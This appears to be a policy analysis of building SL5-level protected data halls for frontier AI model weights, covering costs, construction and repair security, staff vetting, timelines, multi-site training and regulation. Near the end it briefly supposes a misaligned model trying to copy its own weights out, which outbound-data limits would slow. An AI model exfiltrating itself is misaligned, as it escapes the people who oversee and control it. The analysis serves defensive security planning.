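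The cost of slower research is the hardest to estimate. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as US government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers. She gave no figure, and the loss would differ between a team that writes code all day and one that mostly waits for long training runs. As an illustration, if protection reduced the useful research from a campus by 10%, the developer would waste about $700 million of its $7 billion annual cost. That is almost nine times the high-case guard budget. After a year, the developer would also be about five weeks behind.

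Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of $550 million a year in wasted computing time may understate what a delay costs a developer in a close race. They point out that developers use new capacity to train better models, which attract customers and help with the next round of research. But the same race makes the weights more valuable to a thief, and the estimate doesn't count what a developer saves by preventing a theft.

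The totals also leave out protection against destruction, which could be costly in a war zone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after fighting began in 2026, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that price, insuring all of a $31.2 billion campus would cost about $1.6 billion a year, if insurers would cover that much. In their own scenarios, they assume lower annual premiums of 0.5% of capital costs for a short war and 1% for a long one. For this campus, that would be $156 million to $312 million a year, roughly two to four times the cost of the largest guard force in the campus cost estimate.

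## Staffing and building a protected campus in time

A developer that can afford a protected campus also needs people it can trust to build and run it, and it needs them before a state has reason to make the weights a top-priority target. Extra money helps only a little with finding these people or getting them in place sooner.

### Thousands of builders before the doors lock

Construction workers have better access to a server hall than almost any later intruder, because they can reach the inside of every wall before it is sealed. Press reports in 2025 put the number of workers at the Abilene site at about 6,000 a day. They work for many subcontractors, and the crews change as the job moves from concrete to cabling.

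For SCIFs inside the United States, ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* makes a site security manager responsible for writing the security plan required before any construction contract and for inspecting the work periodically. Random searches at the gates, identity checks and vehicle inspections are optional. The specifications give preference to US citizens, but Adamo Security, a SCIF contractor, says that requiring citizenship can shrink the pool of bidders and raise the price.

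The domestic rules give less guidance on materials. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a slide deck from a society of military engineers, lists procurement, shipping and storage among the subjects of a security plan, but each project has to work out the details. The rules for SCIFs abroad are much stricter, and a developer that expects an OC5 attacker could adopt some of them even for a site in Texas.

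One of these stricter rules keeps suppliers from knowing which materials will end up in the SCIF. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), cleared US citizens pick materials at random from deliveries for the whole building. They may take at most 25% of the materials where the threat of technical spying is high, and 35% elsewhere, unless someone can inspect each item. This would work well for a single protected hall at Abilene, since the hall has about 3% of the campus's floor area. If three of the eight buildings were protected, the share would exceed both limits. Materials that nobody can inspect have to travel under constant guard or in containers that reveal tampering.

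Commercial builders work much faster than these rules assume. SpaceXAI built its first Memphis data center in 122 days and started training 19 days after the racks arrived, according to Ambition Capital's investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*. The company started with an existing factory building, so a new campus would take longer. By comparison, Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months.

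Part of the difference comes from the order of the work. Fast builders pour foundations while engineers are still designing the interior, whereas the SCIF rules require the security plan first. A developer could keep much of the commercial speed by splitting the job. Ordinary crews would put up the shell and bring in power and water, with trained observers watching whenever someone fills a trench or runs a pipe through the boundary. Vetted crews would then install the shielding and close the walls. The overseas rules already divide new construction roughly this way and require cleared Americans for the finishing work.

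The split is manageable for one hall. Divided evenly, Abilene's workforce would be about 190 people per hall. If one observer can watch 20 workers, which is a guess, one hall would need about ten observers at a time and the whole campus about 300. Overseas, these observers need Top Secret clearances and training in both surveillance and construction, so hiring 300 of them fast enough for a commercial construction schedule is probably unrealistic.

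### A hundred repairs a day

Once the site is running, most visitors come to fix machines. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of them and faulty accelerator memory another 72.

These 220 faults amount to an annual failure rate of about 9% per accelerator. At that rate, Abilene's roughly 400,000 accelerators would have about 36,000 faults a year, or 100 a day, and a single hall would have about three a day. The real number of visits could easily be half or double this, because technicians can clear some faults remotely, Meta's 220 faults don't include broken cables, fans or power supplies, and newer chips may fail at a different rate.

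On the safer reading of the SL5 Standard's rules, an outside technician in a Red Zone needs two escorts from SenL-5, the most trusted staff. The table assumes that a repair takes an hour at the rack, and that a protected site adds half an hour for the vestibule, searches and tool checks. It also assumes four accelerators per tray, the unit that technicians slide out of a rack, and allows for leave and sickness.

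| Work across the whole campus | Employees needed |
| --- | --- |
| Repairs at an ordinary site, one technician each | 21 |
| Repairs by an outside technician with two escorts | 94, including 63 escorts |
| Repairs by two of the developer's own SenL-5 technicians | 63 |
| Ten-minute inspection of every tray by a pair, weekly | About 1,000 |
| The same inspection, quarterly | About 76 |

The developer would therefore need fewer people to train and vet its own technicians than to escort someone else's. If it has to use outsiders, one pair of escorts could watch two technicians at neighboring racks. The SCIF rules would allow this because they let the security officer set the ratio of escorts to visitors.

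A single hall needs about ten people to keep a pair available at all hours, though it has only three repairs a day. Leaving night-time faults until morning would be cheaper. At Abilene's annual cost of about $7 billion, four idle accelerators waste less than $200 a day, so the hall only needs enough spare machines to keep its work going.

Inspections could require far more staff than repairs if the developer follows RAND's weekly schedule. Each inspection would probably take longer than ten minutes, because the methods Thiergart and colleagues list include X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Replacement parts need the same checks, so the site should keep a stock of parts that have already passed.

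Inspectors also have to look for devices that a manufacturer or shipper added. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage or spying devices into US data centers. Thiergart thinks moving the supply chain to the US would take too long, so the site will have to rely on tests. A Defense Department program certifies trusted factories for some components, but private companies can use it only if they have a government contract.

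### The five vetting tiers

At all five of the SL5 Standard's sensitivity levels, staff fill out a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The obligations then increase with access:

| Level | What the employee agrees to |
| --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
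| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel and following rules for joint approvals |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving |

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Oddly, both intervals are longer than under RAND's SL3, which calls for screening staff with sensitive access every six months. Continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference.

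SenL-5 combines permission to enter unescorted with permission to access the weights, and a large site would do better to separate them. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, but repairs alone would need 63 people who can enter unescorted. A technician who replaces trays doesn't need permission to read or copy the weights. A separate tier for such technicians, with equally strict vetting but no access to the model, would keep the number of people authorized to access the weights small.

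### What a private employer may check

US law allows private employers to check criminal records, past jobs and education, within limits. If a developer hires a screening company, federal law requires the developer to notify applicants, get their written consent and share the report with them before rejecting them because of it. Most private employers may not use lie detectors in hiring, though intelligence agencies do. Private employers also can't search the intelligence files that might link an applicant to a foreign service. A well-prepared spy with a real degree and no criminal record could pass every check the developer can make.

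Some states add further limits. In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal history. The state also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, which would weaken the restrictions on former SenL-5 staff. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether their monitoring is feasible in these two states.

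Restricting hiring by citizenship is even more difficult. Without a law or government contract that requires it, an employer generally can't favor citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents. It has more freedom to turn away people on temporary visas, but many AI researchers hold them. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats the large number of Chinese nationals at US developers as a serious insider threat, because the Chinese government can pressure them through their families and finances. Thiergart thinks developers can't replace their many non-citizen staff, and that the US should welcome anyone who passes a suitable new vetting process.

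Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different jobs. A developer can probably find enough citizens to replace trays and guard doors. It has far less choice among the researchers who know how to train the model, so it could let them work on the protected network without giving them direct access to the weights.

Government clearances would give the developer better information about applicants, but in late 2024 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, not counting the slowest 10% of cases. To get one, an employee also needs a government sponsor or a job on a classified contract, and ordinarily has to be a US citizen.

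The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to preview the task force's revised rules, describes two ways to screen staff. The government can investigate them under a formal partnership, or developers can run the SenL system themselves. The task force considers the partnership stronger but says it may require new legal authority. A developer should probably start with SenL now and seek government clearances for the few dozen people with the most access.

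### A timetable for 2028 or 2029

Once a developer decides to switch to SL5, the switch should take at most six months, or only one to three according to Lisa Thiergart of the Institute for Security and Technology. The building, chips and vetted staff therefore have to be ready before the decision, which leaves little time to meet the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

For a site that is to operate at SL5 on January 1, 2029, the latest starting dates would be roughly:

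| Task | Time needed | Latest start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and make accelerators with new protections | About three years | January 2026 |
| Plan, build and approve the facility | 12 to 24 months | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Get Top Secret clearances | About eight months | May 2028 |
| Switch to SL5 | Up to six months | July 2028 |

The time given for accelerators is a rough industry norm. New security features have to be in the design before "tapeout", when the chip's plans go to the factory. If chipmakers didn't include the necessary features by early 2026, a site opening in January 2029 will open without them. Chips whose design starts now would arrive around the end of 2029, just within the task force's target.

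The building could still be ready in time, especially if it is a new hall on a campus that already has power. A new campus might have to wait for electricity. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is sold out beyond 2030, according to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*.

A developer could use the finished hall for ordinary work until it decides to switch. That would avoid wasting the chips, but an intruder could plant devices while security was lower. The developer would then have to inspect or replace every machine during the six-month switch. At half an hour per tray, a pair of inspectors would spend over 1,500 hours on one hall, so several pairs could finish in a few months. Shielding and construction checks can't wait until the switch.

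The attacker's timetable may be shorter. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate large research teams in early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone achieves SL5.

### Training across several sites

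Developers increasingly want to train one model at several sites, because a single site may not have enough power. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and Microsoft built a network to connect its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin.

In a common method of training across sites, each site processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then exchange and combine the results before the next training step. For a two-terabyte model, an uncompressed update can be about two terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send about 200 gigabytes per second.

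The SL5 Standard's ban on direct links between Weight Enclaves and its limit on outgoing data make this impossible. The draft doesn't quantify the limit, but RAND's SL4 limit of 5% a year would allow about 3.2 kilobytes per second for this model. Training in ten-second steps would need about 60 million times that rate.

Carrying drives between sites avoids the network limit, but the sites could exchange updates only about once a day, or every 8,640 steps. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, let groups of machines train separately for 500 steps between exchanges with little loss in quality, though only on small models. Exchanges once a day would be 17 times less frequent. Thiergart and colleagues suggest trying daily exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Each site could generate many attempts with slightly outdated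 weights.

The drives would also create a new target. Two sites that each sent one update a day would ship 730 a year. An update is not a complete model, but a thief with an older copy of the model could use the updates to improve it. Encryption would help, as long as the keys traveled separately. RAND's SL5 would not allow these shipments, because one site's updates would total 60 terabytes a month, 1,200 times RAND's limit for data leaving the isolated network.

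The size of the largest possible training run therefore depends on how "facility" is defined. If all eight buildings at Abilene count as one facility and share an enclave, a developer could connect them through armored conduits and train on 400,000 accelerators. If each building is a separate facility, the limit falls to about 50,000. The draft mentions protected connections between buildings but doesn't settle this question. Treating the campus as one facility would allow the larger run, but it would also let an attacker who got into one building reach the weights in all of them.

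### Can it be done by 2029?

Optimism is most justified for a small site that runs finished models, which RAND already considers buildable. Maintaining one hall takes only dozens of vetted people, and fixed software avoids the conflict with multi-site training. Thiergart's team is already building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. In 2025, Thiergart thought that the effort was about three years late but could still succeed, and that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive.

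The pessimistic case is stronger for a gigawatt training campus. The campus would need hundreds of trained observers during construction, accelerators that may not exist until the end of 2029, and vetting that private employers can't do well on their own. Researchers would also have to give up most training across distant sites. More money could shorten construction, but a private company can't use it to get access to intelligence files or add features to chips already in production.

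A developer that starts planning in early 2027 could therefore probably build a protected hall for finished models by the end of 2028. It seems unlikely to complete a full training campus by 2029 unless it accepts weaker chips and relies more on guards, shielding and inspections.

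## Who would require, pay for and check the protection

US law doesn't require a developer to start building a protected hall, even if it could finish one in time. Nevo argues that developers won't do enough by themselves, and wants the US government to organize the work and pay for much of it. The alternatives are to trust the companies, rely on customers and insurers, or make security a condition of government contracts, land or permits. US policy in late 2026 contains some of each.

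### Why developers may protect too little

Developers have good reasons to guard their weights because weights are valuable, but Nevo expects developers to underinvest, partly because other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling access to it. If the thief is a state that uses the model for weapons or hacking, the developer may never find out.

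Competition makes this worse. If strict security reduces a developer's useful research by 10%, as in the earlier illustration, a developer that adopts it alone falls about five weeks further behind its rivals every year. A common rule would keep the developers it covers from losing ground to one another, though it wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

Nevo also expects attackers to benefit from new AI tools sooner than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve a tool before they rely on it.

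This argument is weaker for a developer that is close to automating AI research. Most of its model's value would come from work inside the company, and a thief could use the model to do the same work, so the developer could lose much more of its own money from a theft. But it still wouldn't bear all the harm if someone used the stolen model to make a biological weapon.

### Nevo's sprint to SL5

Nevo proposes a national program lasting two to three years, coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House science office. Besides the pilot sites and large government facilities described earlier, the program would include:

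- quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using physical break-ins, insiders' passwords and previously unknown software flaws
- access for chip designers to anti-tamper technology that the government has so far been reluctant to share
- better screening of AI staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent
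- faster clearances for key people in industry, so that agencies can share intelligence with them.

The government-owned sites would operate much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Nevo wants the tools for SL5 to be ready but doesn't want developers to move to it immediately. The government could later require the use of these tools, reward it or leave it voluntary. This makes the program easier to support, but it postpones the hardest decision. If competition discourages developers from buying security today, it will also discourage them from adopting stricter security later, even if someone else has designed it.

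### Companies, customers and insurers

The current US approach relies mostly on the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The commitment calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce it, and President Trump still opposes federal legislation.

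The commitments Duball describes are about monitoring models and keeping them from hacking other systems. They don't mention buildings, although the companies could ask their auditors to visit some.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This would work badly for server halls, because a competitor's inspector would learn where the weak points are. Colossus 1 is a partial exception, because a competitor already runs that building.

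Customers have limited reasons to insist on SL4 or SL5. A bank that uses a model over the internet wants the service to stay up and its data to stay private, but it loses little if a foreign government gets a copy of the model. A government that uses the same model for defense would lose much more.

Insurers would struggle to price the risk of weight theft because they have few cases to learn from. A payout would also go to the developer rather than to the people harmed by the stolen model. Insurers know much more about fires, and increasingly about war damage, so they could reward operators for spreading out their chillers or keeping spare capacity in another region. They are therefore more likely to improve protection against destruction than against theft.

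### Conditions on defense contracts

Congress has used the government's position as a customer to promote AI security. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems that the department acquires. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explicitly covers model weights. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for systems used in areas such as intelligence and military command.

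The department must then write the requirements into its procurement rules. Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI* that they will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks defense contractors' security. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. A cloud provider with a defense contract could have duties of its own. A landlord whose only contract is with the developer would have duties only if the developer included the requirements in the lease.

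The larger gap is that section 1513 covers only what the department acquires. It would place no requirements on a developer that keeps its best model for its own research, the main case the SL5 Standard is meant for. The section requires a progress report to Congress after 180 days, in June 2026, but sets no deadline for finishing the framework. Its passage on the most capable attackers mentions "cyber threat actors", so the department could write demanding rules for network security and weaker ones for physical security.

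The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Given the earlier estimates, that comparison could favor protecting a single hall over enclosing a whole campus.

The U.S. Congress has also considered reporting rules. A Senate bill lists theft of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply the department with frontier models. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft for next year's defense act, includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

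### Federal land, permits and missing standards

The government could ask for more security in exchange for land and permits, because developers are eager to build quickly. The think tank IFP has proposed such a trade, in which developers could build faster in return for better security.

So far, the government has mostly offered to speed up data-center construction. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) tells the departments of the Interior and Energy to offer sites for large data-center projects, and lets the Defense Department lease land on military bases. Leases on bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", but these concern the safety of the base and its troops, not necessarily that of the tenant's model. The order also revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that linked the use of federal sites to security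 measures at the data centers.

The Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025) likewise describes the order as mainly about permits and resources. A lease could still include strict security terms, but the order doesn't require any.

A contract or lease also needs a standard to refer to. NIST is writing several overlays for AI systems, which are sets of additions to its SP 800-53 catalog, like the SL5 Standard. But the latest draft listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is an outline from January 2026 for organizations that use predictive AI. The overlay for AI developers is still only a proposed use case. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

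NIST's separate draft on AI data centers does not cover the building. An official who wanted to put physical security requirements into a lease today would have to write them or borrow from the SL5 Standard, which its drafters consider unfinished.

The UK is moving toward regulating the operator directly. It classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would give larger ones legal security duties. These duties would apply whoever the customer is, so they would avoid the gap that section 1513 leaves for private research. However, the bill is mainly meant to keep essential services running, and an operator could satisfy a regulator that it does so without searching for hidden devices or shielding anything.

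### Vetting, intelligence and guards from the government

The government can also provide things that developers can't buy. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July 2025 plan called for data centers for military and intelligence use that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". RAND describes OC5 in similar terms. The plan gave the Defense Department the lead in writing technical standards for these sites, according to Breaking Defense. Researchers at IAPS welcomed the goal but said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, urgently needed to fund work on secure AI hardware and supply chains.

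Those sites are for the government's own work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, offers help to private developers. It gave defense, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint attack exercises and improve the physical security of data centers. The memorandum also calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities.

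Much of this resembles a smaller version of Nevo's sprint. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) points out that the partnerships are voluntary. The memorandum doesn't set a budget for them or specify how many employees the agencies would vet.

The government's most valuable offer may be help with vetting, because private employers can't search intelligence files. Government guards would add less, since developers can hire armed guards themselves and guards are a small part of the cost of protecting a campus. But the Energy and Defense departments may disable drones at certain sites, which private guards aren't allowed to do. A data hall on one of those departments' sites might therefore get protection from drones that a developer couldn't buy elsewhere.

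A sensible split would therefore have developers pay for walls, doors and guards, which also protect their own business, and the government pay for vetting, intelligence and expert attackers. Nevo's argument about harm to outsiders could justify a further subsidy for the most expensive measures, such as full shielding. But subsidizing the entire $120 million to $410 million cost of protecting a hall would partly pay wealthy companies for things they would have bought anyway.

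### Who certifies the building

Someone has to decide whether the finished building meets the standard. A government official accredits a SCIF, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets the developer's chief security officer or site security manager do this instead. Under the SCIF rules, a separate official approves the site security manager's plan and work, while the draft would allow one employee to write the plan, inspect the work and approve the result.

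A certificate from the security chief still has some value, because the chief is a named person who can enter every room, read every log and recheck the site whenever it changes. But the chief's employer has spent billions on chips that sit idle until the hall opens, so the chief may be under pressure to sign.

This kind of pressure already exists. OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before one of its models was involved in a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report that Duball relays. That case was about testing software, but an employee who finds a gap in a shielded wall the week before a data center opens would face a similar problem.

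A government official who accredits a site has no stake in the developer's schedule, may know about secret attack methods and can refuse to let classified work begin. Other agencies normally accept the accreditation unless the first one waived a requirement. But outsiders learn only that the site passed, not what the inspectors found. The official also applies rules designed to protect classified documents and conversations, which don't limit how fast weights can leave a server hall. The accrediting agency may also want to use the model that runs there.

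| Who checks | What it gives a skeptical outsider | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's security chief | A named person who knows the whole site | The employer wants the hall open |
| An outside auditor | A second opinion | The developer pays and may choose what the auditor sees |
| A government attack team | Results of real attempts to get in | Surviving a few attempts doesn't prove the site can stop OC5 |
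| A government accrediting official | Secret knowledge and the power to refuse | The findings stay secret, and the government may want the model |

The number of bad sites that would pass matters most to the outsider. Take an invented example in which half of all finished sites meet the standard. If security chiefs certify every good site and 60% of the bad ones, a certified site has about a 63% chance of being good. If government officials accredit 95% of the good sites and 10% of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 90%. Nobody has measured the real rates. A good way to start would be to build known faults into a test hall and see which inspectors find them.

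As a compromise, CMMC lets contractors with less sensitive information assess themselves but requires a government assessment for those at the highest level. If the framework under section 1513 works the same way, a company's self-assessment might be enough for an SL3 site but not for an SL5 one.

A developer that doesn't want to wait could ask the government for an attack team under NSPM-11 and publish a short summary of the results. The summary could give the date, the buildings tested, the class of attacker imitated and whether the team got in, but leave out details that would help a thief. It should also state whether the developer has fixed any problems the team found. This would be more convincing than a signature from the developer's own security chief, though someone who distrusts the government would want independent testers as well.

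### If rivals catch up or the weights leak by network

One objection to this spending is that model weights lose their value quickly. If competitors match a model within six months, a state could wait, or use a rival's model, instead of stealing the weights.

But the building outlasts the model, so the same walls can protect each new one. The cost per model can be estimated with Epoch AI's factor of 0.13, which converts building costs into annual costs. Protecting one hall would cost about $8 million to $27 million per half year. Protection that cut the chance of a theft in that time by ten percentage points would pay for itself if preventing a theft were worth at least $80 million to $270 million. For the whole campus, preventing a theft would have to be worth about $1.8 billion to $6.4 billion. The objection is therefore much stronger against enclosing a campus than against enclosing a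 hall.

A short lead can also be very valuable. If a model speeds up AI research, a thief who gets it six months early can use those months to build the next model. Protection against sabotage remains valuable even if competitors have equally good models, because the developer still needs its own model to work properly.

The related worry that weights will leak over the network anyway is harder to answer. Physical access is only one of Nevo's nine categories of known attacks, and a developer that a criminal gang could hack from abroad gains little from a metal wall. Such a developer should fix its network first, but it should start designing the hall before that work is finished, because construction takes much longer. It can reasonably put off the most expensive shielding until its network defenses can stop attackers as capable as those the shielding is meant to stop.

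### Who controls a protected model

SL5 would give a few vetted people control of the most capable models, in facilities where outsiders couldn't see what was happening. Only rich companies could afford it, and a government that supplied the guards, the vetting and the building would gain influence over whatever ran inside.

This concern has some basis in US policy. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 sets a policy that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The civil-liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service"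 to constitutional rights. EPIC's criticism concerns the government's use of AI, not the security of data centers, but a company that relies on the government for vetting and guards may find it harder to refuse the government's requests.

However, leaving weights poorly protected would give power to whichever state or criminal group stole them first, and the public would probably never get a copy. A better response is to separate guarding a model from deciding how it is used. An accrediting official can inspect a building without having any authority over the model, whereas a government that owns the building could shut the developer out. The power objection is therefore stronger against Nevo's government-owned sites than against inspections or help with vetting.

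The SL5 Standard's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights could also help. Both people can currently be employees of the developer. If one had to come from outside both the company and the executive branch, neither the company nor the executive branch could secretly use or alter the model alone. But each additional person with this authority is another person a spy could bribe.

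### Safety research inside the enclave

Strict security could also slow the research meant to make models safe. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, would have to run their code inside the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding there, so staff would have to test and sign even a small script before running it. These researchers often try a small change, look at the result and try another. If each approval took a day, ten small experiments that now fit into an afternoon would take two working weeks.

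Outside researchers would have an even harder time. Most would lack the vetting to enter alone, and many work at universities or in other countries. A federal review program could add to the delays. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, under the program's unpublished terms, the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments for up to 30 days, and the developer's own employees, possibly including those who study the model's safety, would have limited access.

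Some of this is avoidable. The strictest rules apply only to the models a developer decides to protect, so researchers can develop their methods on older or smaller models. Staff could also approve a general tool once, such as one that reads selected parts of the model's internal state, and let researchers choose the settings without a new review. The tool would need limits, since someone could otherwise use it to copy the weights piece by piece.

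Strict security also has a safety benefit, because a limit on outgoing data would slow a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out, as well as a thief. Nevo adds that preparing for SL5 doesn't by itself slow anyone down, because developers would adopt the measures only when they needed them. That is true of research but less true of security engineering, because the engineers would have to build the new systems while still protecting the old ones. Before committing to a building, developers could run a few interpretability projects under the draft's rules to find out how much safety work would suffer. If the researchers spent most of their time waiting, developers could change the approval process.
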